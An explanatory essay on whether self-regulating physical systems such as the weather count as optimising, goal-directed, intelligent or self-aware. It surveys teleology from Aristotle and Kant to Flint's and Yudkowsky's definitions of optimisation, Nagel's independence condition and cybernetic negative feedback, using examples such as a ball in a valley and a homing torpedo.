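# Self-regulating physical systems such as the weather: whether they are optimising agents, intelligent or self-aware

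## The question and the ideas it rests on

Self-regulating physical systems keep some of their properties within limits, or return to an earlier condition after a disturbance, without anyone steering them. The atmosphere is the most familiar large example. Sunlight heats the tropics more than the poles, and mid-latitude storms reduce the temperature difference by carrying warm air poleward and cold air towards the equator. The climate also recovers from disturbances such as large volcanic eruptions, which can put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. There it forms a haze of fine droplets that reflects sunlight and cools the surface. Most of the droplets settle out within a few years, and the temperature moves back towards its earlier level.

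Both kinds of behaviour look goal-directed. The storm seems to aim at evening out heat, and the climate at restoring a preferred temperature. This kind of description is plainly right for a person who closes a window on a cold day. Philosophers, engineers and biologists disagree about whether it is ever literally true of something like the weather.

Five separate claims tend to run together in this debate:

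- The system tends towards an end state: from many starting conditions it arrives at the same one, or the same few.
- It regulates a quantity, such as a temperature, keeping it within a range despite disturbances.
- It has goals, so that an end explains what it does.
- It is intelligent, meaning that it can reach goals in many different environments, including by learning.
- It is aware of itself, meaning that it represents itself as itself.

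None of these follows from the one above it. Sugar in a cup of tea spreads until the concentration is the same everywhere, but it doesn't regulate anything. A kitchen oven regulates its temperature, but whether it has a goal is disputed. A tick that drops onto a passing mammal may well have a goal, but it has little more than one routine for reaching it. An animal can solve a wide range of problems, but that doesn't show that it has any idea of itself. Consciousness, in the sense of having any experience at all, is also distinct from having an idea of oneself, since a creature might feel pain without representing itself as the one who feels it.

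Each claim therefore needs its own argument. The climate's recovery after an eruption is evidence of an end state, and perhaps of regulation, but it does not settle whether the climate has goals, intelligence or self-awareness. The word "self-regulating" can suggest that a system has a self, but it means only that the regulation does not come from outside, just as a "self-closing" door is one that closes without being pushed.

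### States, attractors and feedback

The claims about end states and regulation have fairly exact meanings in the mathematics of systems that change over time. The angle and speed of a playground swing describe its condition at any instant. All the possible pairs of angle and speed make up the swing's state space. Each pair is one point in that space, and the swing traces a path through it as it moves. The atmosphere also has a state space, with a vast number of dimensions for the temperature, pressure, wind and moisture at every place.

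Left alone, the swing loses energy to friction and ends up hanging still. That resting state is an attractor, a state or set of states towards which a system moves from many starting points. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle or, in some simple models of the weather, a complicated set of states that the system moves through without ever repeating.

The basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to a given attractor. A rocker light switch has two attractors, on and off. It springs back after a light press, but a press past the halfway point flips it to the other position. Similarly, any system with more than one attractor recovers from disturbances that leave it inside its basin, while a disturbance large enough to push it out sends it to a different attractor. A system that has recovered many times may therefore not recover from a larger disturbance.

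When a system returns to an earlier state, the cause is usually negative feedback, in which a change in a quantity has effects that reduce the change. Hot tea, for example, loses heat faster the hotter it is. If D is the difference in temperature between the tea and the room, then to a good approximation dD/dt = −kD, where k is a positive number that depends on the cup and its surroundings. The difference shrinks by the same fraction every minute. The equation also covers iced tea, for which D starts out negative and rises towards zero. If the minus sign were a plus, even the smallest difference would grow at an increasing rate. This is positive feedback, in which a change has effects that enlarge it. A familiar example is the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, which stops growing only when the amplifier reaches its maximum output.

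Regulation means keeping a quantity within a range despite disturbances, by whatever mechanism. A mountain lake that spills over a lip of rock does this. In a wet month the level rises and more water runs out over the lip, which keeps the rise small. In a dry month the outflow dwindles. An oven also has a set point, a reference value held in the system that the device compares with the regulated quantity. The cook turns the dial to 180 degrees, a sensor measures the temperature, and the heating element switches on or off according to the difference. A distinct part of the oven measures the temperature and compares it with the set point, while nothing in the lake measures the level or compares it with anything. The boundary is less sharp than it looks, though, since someone could say that the rock lip serves the same function as the dial.

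This difference is relevant to goals. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) divide processes that reach end states into terminal and target-directed ones. A terminal process runs on its own until it can go no further, as when two magnets pull together until they touch, or frozen food left on a counter thaws until it reaches room temperature. External conditions determine where it stops, and nothing in the process would count as success or failure. A target-directed process involves work that starts from a local source and changes what would otherwise have happened, as when a person pulls the magnets apart or puts on a coat. Stirring sugar into tea also counts because it changes how fast the sugar dissolves, even though the sugar would have dissolved anyway.

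A storm draws its energy from the contrasts it wears away, so Deacon and García-Valdecasas class self-organising flows, such as vortices in air, as terminal. Storms can seem hard to place in this scheme because, like stirring, they speed up mixing that would happen more slowly without them, but the energy for stirring comes from the person with the spoon.

### Ends in nature, from Aristotle to Kant

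Aristotle thought that things without minds could have ends. He held that a full explanation of a thing includes its final cause, the end for which it exists or happens, as well as its material, its form and whatever set it going. The end of an acorn, for example, is to become an oak. He did not think that acorns or nature deliberate, but he thought it absurd to deny ends in nature merely because nobody can see an agent deliberating. He applied the idea to lifeless matter too, holding that earth, air, fire and water each tend towards a natural place unless something prevents them.

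Early modern philosophers attacked this way of explaining things. Francis Bacon, at the start of the seventeenth century, accepted final causes in metaphysics but wanted them out of physics, where he thought they had kept people from looking for physical causes. Baruch Spinoza went further and called them human inventions. He argued that people are conscious of their desires but ignorant of what causes them. Because they know that they act for ends, they assume everything else does too, and when they meet storms and earthquakes they conclude that the gods are angry. In Spinoza's example, a stone falls from a roof and kills a man. If someone explains that the wind was blowing, a believer in final causes asks why it blew just then, then why the sea had become rough the day before, and keeps asking until the only answer left is the will of God.

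Spinoza also complained that final causes turn nature upside down by treating an effect as a cause. The worry is about backward causation, since the oak does not exist while the acorn is growing and so cannot be what makes it grow. Deacon and García-Valdecasas answer this worry for human action. A person represents the end in advance, and that representation exists at the time and can have effects. An account of goals in anything else has to find a present feature that plays a similar role. The recovery from the eruption does have a present cause. The cooled surface gives off less heat to space than before, so once the haze thins, the planet takes in more energy than it loses and warms. The dispute is about whether such an imbalance counts as a goal.

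Later writers inherited the problem in the form Immanuel Kant gave it in his *Critique of Judgement* (1790). The book's second half concerns the role of purposes in natural science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains. Kant first argues that a thing's usefulness does not show that it exists for a purpose. Snow protects crops from frost and lets people travel by sleigh, but to say that vapour falls as snow for the sake of those people would be "a very venturesome and arbitrary judgement". Natural causes fully explain the snow without the benefit. A benefit to someone points to a purpose only if that person's existence is itself a purpose of nature, which observation cannot establish. When rivers build new land out of mud, land plants gain the space that sea creatures lose. The same reasoning applies to storms, which make high latitudes easier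 to live in by carrying heat towards the poles. That benefit is no reason to think storms exist in order to carry heat.

Kant then contrasted a watch with a tree. Each part of a watch is there for the sake of the others, but no wheel makes another wheel, and a watch neither replaces a lost part nor repairs itself. Its form comes from a maker who had an idea of the whole. A tree produces other trees of its kind, and it grows by turning outside matter into its own substance. It produces its leaves and also depends on them, since stripping them repeatedly will kill it. Kant called such a thing an "organised and self-organising being", whose parts are "organs reciprocally producing each other". Nunez, in *Kant on Vital Forces and the Analogy with Life*, writes that it is as if the watch and its parts were themselves the watchmaker.

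The "as if" is essential because, for Kant, as Nunez explains, an end in the full sense implies a creator with an intention, and nobody has insight into any such cause of trees. The idea of a natural purpose is therefore regulative, meaning that it guides research by prompting a botanist to ask what a leaf is for, but is not a claim about how the tree came to be. Kant added that no one can prove that mechanism is incapable of producing organisms. But he held that organisms are the only things in nature that, considered in themselves, need to be thought of this way, which excludes snow, rivers and wind.

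### How "self-organised" came to cover machines and storms

The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller (2008), in *Organisms, Machines, and Thunderstorms*, credits Kant with introducing the term "self-organisation" and finds that engineers of the mid-twentieth century gave it a very different meaning. Kant had used it to distinguish organisms from machines, while the engineers wanted principles that covered both and hoped to build machines that behaved like animals. The encyclopedia article *Self organization* dates the term's arrival in modern science to the work of W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and engineer, in 1947. Others in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, also adopted it. One of them, Heinz von Foerster, organised a conference on the principles of self-organisation at the University of Illinois in June 1960.

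Keller (2009), in the second part of *Organisms, Machines, and Thunderstorms*, describes how the cyberneticians' programme ended. Von Foerster and Marshall Yovits of the US Office of Naval Research tried to make self-organisation a central topic of American research, but Marvin Minsky's rival vision of artificial intelligence won out, and conferences on self-organisation almost ceased for nearly twenty years from the mid-1960s. Meanwhile, physicists and mathematicians had begun to study how patterns arise by themselves in matter through which energy flows, including thunderstorms, and "self-organisation" came to refer to that work. Keller argues that this research owed a good deal to Soviet mathematics on the stability of dynamical systems, and little or nothing to Kant. It also moved the boundary again, grouping organisms with storms because both arise spontaneously, and separating them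 from machines, which someone has to design.

Regular shapes are weaker evidence of purpose than the traveller in one of Kant's examples supposed. The traveller finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of an apparently uninhabited country and concludes at once that a rational being made it, because wind and sea could not have. But a thin layer of oil heated from below will form a honeycomb of hexagonal cells on its own.

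The change of meaning also means that we can't infer that storms have purposes just because organisms do and both are called self-organised. In Kant's sense, the parts of a self-organised thing produce and maintain one another, while in the physicists' sense a pattern forms without anyone imposing it. Deacon and García-Valdecasas point out that the physicists' sense need not involve an individual self, because the pattern results from the material and the energy driven through it. A storm's parts might turn out to produce and maintain one another to some extent, but calling the storm self-organised in the physicists' sense does not show that they do.

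### Three positions on goals

Modern answers to the question of goals fall into three broad positions. One holds that goals are real physical features that an investigator could find in a system. Its defenders disagree about which feature matters. A 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, a founding text of cybernetics, identified purpose with negative feedback. More recently Alex Flint, who writes on the theory of agents, has defined an optimising system as one that moves from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states despite perturbations. On this position, the weather either has the relevant feature or lacks it. The risk is that the chosen feature may be too common to distinguish systems with goals from, for example, a cup of tea cooling to room temperature.

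Another position treats goals as useful descriptions. People credit something with a goal because doing so helps them predict or investigate it, and the test for a storm is whether this helps a forecaster in a way that the physics does not. Kant's regulative principle is an ancestor of this view. He thought that only organisms, considered in themselves, call for such a description, but he allowed that they can lead people to think about the whole of nature in the same way. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomy" to describe end-directedness without any commitment to Aristotle's final causes. Someone using the term would say that a sea turtle swims to the beach and lays its eggs, not that it swims there in order to lay them. Deacon and García-Valdecasas object that the new word neither explains end-directedness nor explains it away. The objection is fair, but someone who thinks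 goals belong to the description will not think that an explanation is missing.

The remaining position is that only living or minded things have goals. The minded version is stricter because it requires a desire or a representation of the end, which trees and storms both lack. For the version that starts from life, Keller (2010), in *Self-Organization, Self-Assembly, and the Inherent Activity of Matter*, offers the water cycle as a test case. Rain falls on mountains, rivers carry it to the sea, the sun evaporates it, and new clouds bring new rain. Each stage helps to produce the next, yet the philosopher Michael Ruse had observed that no one would want to say the river's function is to make clouds. Ruse thought the cycle lacked some way of judging things useful. Keller replaces that judgement with a sensor that registers when the water level falls too low and a controller that then changes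 the rate of evaporation. She says one could then properly speak of a function. Unlike a household thermostat, the device would help to keep itself going, because holding the water level steady would help to sustain the whole cycle, including the device.

Keller concludes that function, agency and purpose still set organisms apart from thunderstorms. But her test does not refer to cells or biology, so a planet or storm with the kind of sensor and controller she describes would pass it. Deacon and García-Valdecasas also combine two of the positions. They regard goals as physically real, and they locate the simplest ones in a hypothetical virus-like assembly of molecules that rebuilds itself after damage and is much simpler than an ordinary cell. For writers like these, the dispute over the weather is a factual one about whether anything in the atmosphere functions like Keller's sensor and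 controller or like that self-repairing assembly.

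## A ball in a valley: is moving towards an end state optimisation?

A ball released on the side of a smooth valley rolls down, overshoots the lowest point, rolls back and eventually stops at the bottom. The slope pulls it towards the bottom, harder the further away it is, while friction drains its energy. Near the bottom, its distance x from the lowest point roughly follows the equation

m·x″ = −kx − cx′

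where x′ is the ball's velocity, x″ its acceleration and m its mass. The positive number k depends on how sharply the valley curves, and c depends on the friction. As with the playground swing, friction makes rest at the lowest point an attractor.

A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from many starting points, and it still gets there if someone pushes it on the way. Several accounts of goals rely on these two features, yet few people would say that the ball wants to reach the bottom. Anyone who holds such an account has to accept the ball as a simple case of goal-directedness or say what it lacks.

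### Flint's definition and his test cases

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that moves from a broad basin of attraction to a small set of target states despite disturbances. A computer program that minimises a function fits this definition, and so does a team of people building a house. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the builders put it back up, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint. Flint treats the builders, their materials and the site as one physical system, so he doesn't need to say beforehand which part does the optimising.

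The ball meets the definition too. The system is the ball and the valley, the basin is every position in the valley, and the target is the bottom. The basin ends at the rim, so if someone kicks the ball over it, the ball will roll somewhere else. The system also can't absorb some changes at all. If the ball became a cube, for example, it would no longer roll to the bottom.

Flint's other simple example of an optimising system is a tree in a sealed box of soil and air, a hundred metres along each side. Almost every arrangement of the atoms in the box is a haze of gas, and only a minute fraction include a living tree. From any of those, even one where the tree is still a seed, the system moves towards arrangements with a full-grown tree. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but doesn't stop its growth, and the tree may even sprout again from a stump. A sealed box would eventually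 run out of usable energy, so Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or considering only what the system does up to some fixed time.

He gives billiard balls in motion as an example of a system that isn't optimising. If someone shifts one ball while the others are rolling, they come to rest in a different arrangement, so no particular arrangement is a target. This is true of the balls' positions, but the state of the table also includes their speeds, which fall to zero from every starting point, however often someone nudges a ball. "All the balls are at rest" is therefore a small target set with a large basin, and the table meets the definition as written.

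The universe as a whole raises a similar difficulty. According to the second law of thermodynamics, a closed system moves towards maximum disorder, which looks like a target with an enormous basin. Flint replies that nearly all arrangements of matter are already at or near maximum disorder. The target set is almost as large as the basin, so the universe is at most "an extremely weak optimizing system". But the same way of counting would disqualify the ball. As the ball slows, its energy turns into heat in the ground and the air, and atoms can be arranged in vastly more ways with the energy spread out as heat than with the energy in a rolling ball. The ball's target is small only if we describe the ball by its position and speed and ignore the atoms. Flint's test therefore gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen how to describe the system, and his definition includes no rule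 for choosing.

Flint contradicts himself about satellites in orbit. In his list of examples, he rejects a satellite as an optimising system because a push sends it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. Later, when he compares his idea with the mathematics of dynamical systems, he cites a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into. The rejection is correct, because a stable limit cycle draws nearby paths onto itself, whereas a satellite with only the Earth's gravity acting on it keeps whatever energy a push gives it and stays in its new orbit. A pendulum clock does have a limit cycle. Friction wears away any extra swing, and the clock's weight or spring builds the swing up again if someone damps it. A real satellite in a low orbit loses energy to the thin air, but this brings it down to Earth and does not restore its old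 orbit.

### The ball with and without a robot

Flint compares optimising systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. He illustrates the differences by adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom.

Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. The ball on its own can absorb changes in its position and velocity. A fence across the slope would stop it, but a capable robot would lift the ball over the fence. Flint places the two cases on a scale of robustness, with no sharp line between them. The robot also adds a weakness, because changing a single bit in its memory might disable it.

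Duality is the extent to which the part of a system that does the optimising can be separated from the part it acts on. The robot and the ball are easy to separate, but the tree is hard to divide this way. Even its DNA is not a separate optimising part, since every cell has a copy and the copies do nothing without the rest of the tree. A ball rolling on its own doesn't divide up either, because the ball, the slope and gravity produce the motion together.

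A system is retargetable if a microscopic change could give it a different target while leaving it just as good at reaching one. Reversing a sign in the robot's program might make it carry the ball to the highest point. Without the robot, changing where the ball comes to rest would require reshaping the valley. The tree is an intermediate case, because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require altering the DNA in all its cells at once. Flint suggests that retargetability points towards the idea of an agent. It also distinguishes the robot from the ball more clearly than robustness does, since a ball alone in a deep and wide enough valley would also be very hard to divert.

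### Optimisation power in bits

Flint presents his definition as an alternative to an earlier one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky measures a process by how small a target it hits. The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting or weighing them. One then works out what share of all the outcomes rank at least as high as the one the process achieved:

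optimisation power = log₂(1 / share)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means a target half the size.

Suppose that a ball starts somewhere in a valley one metre across and comes to rest half a centimetre from the lowest point. If lower is better, the positions at least as good as this one extend half a centimetre to either side, which makes one centimetre in total. That is a hundredth of the valley, so the optimisation power is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. A ball that stopped a full centimetre from the bottom would score 5.6 bits. But the ranking and the weighing are both choices, and different choices give different results for a ball that stops in the same place:

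| Ranking and baseline | Share of outcomes at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lower is better, and every position in the valley counts equally | 1/100 | 6.6 |
| Higher is better | 99/100 | 0.01 |
| Further left is better | about 1/2 | about 1 |
| Lower is better, and the ball could have been anywhere on a kilometre of ground, the rest of it higher | 1/100,000 | 16.6 |
| Lower is better, and the valley is a round bowl in which equal areas count equally | 1/10,000 | 13.3 |
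| Lower is better, and an observer who knows the valley gave the ball a 99% chance of stopping this low | 99/100 | 0.01 |

The original 6.6 bits depend on the assumption that the ball was equally likely to end up anywhere in the valley, which ignores gravity. A robot that carries the ball to the same spot also scores 6.6 bits, because the formula, unlike Flint's robustness measure, doesn't take into account how the ball got there or whether it would have got past a fence. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, makes the baseline explicit as a "default distribution", the outcomes one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Against that baseline, a robot would score almost nothing for carrying the ball to where it would have rolled anyway, and much more for carrying it uphill.

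Yudkowsky thinks that, besides a high score, there must be no simpler description that predicts the outcome without mentioning aims. If a coin always comes up heads, he says, there is no need to add that it wants to. This condition excludes the ball, since we can predict where it will stop from gravity and the slope. But Yudkowsky says explicitly that the condition depends on what the observer knows. A mind powerful enough to model human brains as machinery might not need to credit people with aims either.

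Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, develops Yudkowsky's measure and counts the ball's movement as optimisation. He imagines sending simple probes to a planet hidden by fog. The probes roll into craters that cover the surface, so they end up in clusters far from where they landed. Their resting places would surprise someone who expected them to stay where they fell, but not someone who knew about the craters. The ranking in this example is height, and Altair stresses that a ranking needn't be anyone's preference.

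He also distinguishes the score of a single state from the optimisation between two states, which is the difference between their scores. The simpler measure gives a ball 6.6 bits even if someone places it at the bottom and it never moves, and taking the difference avoids this. If the ball starts 40 centimetres from the lowest point, the positions at least as low cover 80 of the 100 centimetres, so its starting position already scores log₂(100/80), or about 0.3 bits. Rolling to the bottom then adds about 6.3 bits. Altair acknowledges that someone could still watch what a system does, rank that outcome highest and declare the system a powerful optimiser. He thinks this problem can be solved, but because of it, a large number of bits is not in itself evidence of a goal.

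### Bottle caps, livers and one-shot solvers

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, had already objected to definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. A cap on a bottle of water keeps the water in far better than a loose cap or none, so it would meet such a definition, but Filan thinks it is just a rigid object and doesn't optimise anything.

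Flint's definition excludes the capped bottle because the bottle's target set is no smaller than its basin. The water starts inside and stays there, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back in. By this test, a mountain lake that returns to its usual level after heavy rain is an optimising system, but a sealed tank that stays full is not. That seems a reasonable line to draw for regulation, but the test misses goals that are achieved only by preventing disturbances. A guard might stop anyone from touching a chess set without ever putting a displaced piece back. Keeping the pieces in place is plainly the guard's goal, yet the set has no tendency to return to its arrangement once disturbed.

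Filan realised that people could dismiss the bottle cap because it is easy to describe mechanically, so he added a more complicated example, his own liver. He couldn't earn money without a working liver, and it is hard to think of anything else his liver could do that would make him much richer. Still, it seems wrong to say that his liver optimises his bank balance. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, because the person can overcome many obstacles to making money. Whether the liver does the optimising need not have an answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting".

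This avoids the absurd result, but it doesn't fully capture Filan's view that the liver optimises some things, such as stable conditions in the body, though not income. Flint could accept the first part by treating the liver and the rest of the body as a system with its own target, but he couldn't say that the liver itself, rather than the whole body, has the goal. Anyone who thinks of an agent as distinct from its surroundings needs a way to attribute a goal to the agent alone, and Flint's definition deliberately doesn't provide one.

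A further objection concerns programs that solve a problem in one go. Flint's example of an optimising program finds the square root of two by minimising the function (x² − 2)². It starts with a guess, calculates the slope there, takes a small step downhill and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the later steps correct it. (The basin is smaller than Flint suggests, since a negative guess leads to minus the square root of two.) Another program might use algebra to find where the slope is zero and calculate the answer directly. It would not improve a guess step by step, so it would trace no path towards the target, but most people would still call it an optimiser.

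Flint conceded that his definition departs from ordinary usage here. He wanted it to capture the capacity to correct errors. A repeated procedure can shrink an error made partway through, while a one-pass calculation carries it into the answer. It is still odd that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley has this capacity when a program that calculates where the bottom is may not.

### What would exclude the ball?

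Some people who work on these definitions accept that the ball is optimising. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from Altair's research group, Dovetail, calls attractors "boring optimization" and places the more interesting optimisers among agents. It also acknowledges that no formal definition is generally accepted. A reviewer whose critique accompanies Flint's essay argues that Flint's definition is just the standard idea of an attractor, and that an agent must also be able to learn. An agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The ball can't do this, and will settle in a shallow dip on a hillside even if a much deeper valley lies just beyond. The reviewer adds that without a requirement for learning, runaway global warming would count as optimising for higher temperatures.

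Treating every attractor as a goal also makes it hard to explain failure. Mark Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that if a system's goal is whatever state it returns to, a defective system is directed to the wrong goal. For example, a disease that kept someone's blood pressure steady at a dangerous level would give the body a new goal, and the body would not be failing to reach its old one.

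The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness in a way that excludes the ball. His account, as Bedau sets it out, starts with two conditions. A system's behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to things that would otherwise stop it reaching the goal. Mammals, for example, keep the water content of their blood at about 90 per cent. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it. Together, these changes restore the level.

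A pendulum with friction meets both conditions. It ends up hanging straight down wherever it starts, and it returns there after a gust of wind. Nagel recognised that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would also meet them, so the term "goal-directed" would not help to tell systems apart. He therefore required the variables governing the system to be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others.

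In the pendulum, the disturbed variable is the angle θ between the string and the vertical, and the compensating variable is the force that pulls the bob back. That force is mg sin θ, where m is the bob's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a given bob, the angle alone determines the force. At 30 degrees, for example, the force is always half the bob's weight. The pendulum therefore fails the test of independence. In the animal, the laws of physics allow the kidneys to work at a range of rates for a given level of water in the blood. Their rate matches the level only because of how the body is put together.

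Bedau argues that no version of the independence condition works. If it requires only two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum with its bob on a rubber band passes, because the band's length changes with the temperature, which is independent of the force of gravity. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it passes, although adding a magnet surely doesn't give a pendulum a goal. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond only to the water in the blood. Requiring the restoring force to be independent of the disturbance excludes most systems that do have goals, because the force matches the disturbance when they work properly.

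Nagel's later version allows for that last point by requiring independence apart from the match that the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, a spinning device that controls the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects it, its arms can be in any position at any engine speed. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl passes this test too, since smashing the bowl also removes the match between disturbance and restoring force. He concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value.

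The broken bowl is a weaker counterexample than the magnet. A governor remains intact when disconnected, and its arms can still take up any position. Smashing the bowl, by contrast, leaves no separate device that used to push the marble back and could now push it differently. Nagel could therefore require a compensating part that still works when disconnected, but he would then need to explain what counts as a part.

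The independence condition also depends on a distinction between what the laws of nature guarantee and what a particular mechanism brings about. The biologist Daniel McShea objects, in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (2023), that there is no principled way to draw this distinction, since an engine's speed regulator obeys natural laws as much as anything else does. Patrick Suppes, in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012), writes that Nagel meant the laws people know, and accepted that the distinction is relative to that knowledge. Discovering a law could therefore mean that a system no longer counts as having a goal. Nagel noted that physicists before Newton had regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis.

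McShea keeps persistence and plasticity as the typical signs of goal-directedness and drops independence. He compares his view with that of the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who in 2022 identified goal-directedness with movement towards an attractor in a mathematically defined space. Heylighen also requires some autonomy or agency, so he can accept attractors as goals without counting the ball as goal-directed. McShea does count it, but only to a small degree. He thinks a goal-directed thing is guided by a physical field that surrounds it, extends well beyond it and stays stable for long enough to direct its movements. For instance, a bacterium that swims towards food is inside a chemical gradient, and a sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched is inside the Earth's magnetic field. The field is present wherever a current carries the turtle, so the turtle can correct its course.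 This also avoids the old worry about backward causation, because the turtle is guided by a field that already exists rather than by its future arrival.

McShea presents this as an empirical claim about how goal-directed systems work. A car could reach its destination by following a fixed list of turns, without outside guidance, but the smallest error would send it off course. He excludes one billiard ball hitting another because the collision is local and the balls are similar in size. But his notion of a field is broad enough to include the wall of a balloon, since a gas atom inside will follow the balloon across a room wherever in the balloon it starts. By the same reasoning, a bottle would direct the water inside it when someone carries it to another table, a case similar to Filan's example. McShea can reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees, that factors such as the field's complexity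 and precision might increase it, and that these cases rank very low.

A more serious difficulty is his claim that the field is the only possible source of information about the goal. As he describes it, young turtles imprint on the magnetic conditions where they hatch and use them to find their way back as adults. Two turtles from different beaches can therefore swim through the same water, in the same magnetic field, and head for different places. The field provides information about where they are, but their destinations differ because each turtle has retained a different imprint. The ball retains nothing like this. Any ball that starts from rest at a given point on the slope will roll to the same bottom, and sending it elsewhere would require reshaping the valley.

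## A target-seeking torpedo: purpose as negative feedback

A target-seeking torpedo steers itself towards a ship and changes course if the ship turns, whereas the ball in the valley would settle somewhere new only if the valley were reshaped. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls such machines "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that reaching the target is part of how the torpedo works. A gun, by contrast, has a purpose only when someone uses it for one.

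Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Wiener a mathematician and Bigelow an engineer. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their paper grew out of war work. Wiener and Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use an aircraft's track so far to forecast where the aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback that reduces the difference between the present state and an intended one.

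Devices with negative feedback were already ancient. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of the subject, begins with a water clock designed in the third century BC by Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria. It kept the water in a vessel at a constant level, much as the float in a toilet tank does. The new idea was that the same analysis covered machines, animals and people. According to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a study of purpose in biology, Wiener and two colleagues suggested in 1944 calling their group "The Teleological Society".

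### How the torpedo corrects its course

Suppose a torpedo has an underwater microphone on each side of its nose, and a ship lies 20 degrees to the right of the torpedo's heading. The ship's propellers sound louder in the right-hand microphone. A circuit turns the difference in loudness into a voltage, which drives a motor that turns the rudder to the right. The torpedo swings round until the ship is 10 degrees off. The difference in loudness is now smaller, so the rudder turns less, and the next correction leaves an error of 5 degrees. If the ship turns away, the difference grows again and so does the correction.

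If e is the error and g is the strength of the correction, then each round changes the error from e to (1 − g)e, as long as the ship stays roughly where it is. The value of g determines whether the torpedo arrives:

- With g = 0.5, the errors are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 degrees, and the torpedo settles on its target.
- With g = 1.5, they are 20, −10, 5 and −2.5, where a minus sign means that the ship is now to the left. The torpedo overshoots every time but still settles.
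- With g = 2.5, they are 20, −30, 45 and −67.5. The torpedo swings further off with each correction and misses.

Rosenblueth and colleagues described the last kind of failure in a machine that chases a moving light. They noticed a very similar failure in people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. Such a patient's hand is steady at rest but swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, and the water spills. Nahas recounts that Wiener had asked Rosenblueth whether any illness had this effect, and that Rosenblueth recognised it at once. The three suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Physiologists could test this hypothesis, and its value doesn't depend on whether purpose really consists in negative feedback.

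When g is 0.5, the torpedo's error shrinks by the same fraction each round, as does the temperature difference between a cup of tea and the room over equal intervals of time. The arithmetic alone doesn't distinguish the torpedo from the simpler systems, so Rosenblueth and colleagues needed further conditions to say which of these is purposeful.

### A classification of behaviour

Their method was to study an object only through its inputs and outputs. An input is any outside event that changes the object, and an output is any change that the object produces in its surroundings. What the object is made of and how its parts are organised do not come into it. This let them describe a cat and a torpedo in the same terms, although they fully accepted that the two are very different inside. They defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Since that covers almost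 everything, they went on to divide it up:

| Kind of behaviour | What distinguishes it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The object is not the source of the energy | A thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Active but not purposeful | The object supplies the energy, but there is no goal | A clock |
| Purposeful, without feedback | No signal from the goal changes the movement once it has begun | A snake striking at a frog |
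| Purposeful, with feedback but no prediction | The object heads for where the target is now | An amoeba following a source |
| First-order prediction | The object heads for where the target will be | A cat chasing a mouse |
| Second-order prediction | The thrower must foresee two paths, the target's and the stone's | Throwing a stone at a moving target |
| Higher-order prediction | More has to be foreseen | Shooting with a sling or a bow |

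The torpedo with two microphones is in the same class as the amoeba, since it always turns towards the ship's present position. The anti-aircraft predictor would have been in the same class as the stone-thrower, because it had to allow for the paths of both the aircraft and the shell. The ball in the valley seems to be excluded at the first step because it has no energy source of its own, whereas the torpedo's motor drives it forward and the sound of the ship only steers it.

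The definition of a goal matters most for the later debate. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event, as when the torpedo hits the ship. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to such a condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that a clock's behaviour is purposeful because, although it is orderly and the clock was designed for a purpose, it has no final condition. They acknowledged that "may be interpreted" was vague, but argued that purpose is a physiological fact in at least one case. Someone who decides to drink from a glass does not choose which muscles to use, because the muscles work automatically once the person has chosen to drink.

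Rosenblueth and colleagues were not quite consistent about feedback, writing that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it but then making a separate class for purposeful behaviour without it. This is probably because a snake striking at a frog needs a signal from the frog to start its strike, but moves too fast for any later signal to correct it. They used the word "teleological" only for behaviour that is continually corrected according to its error.

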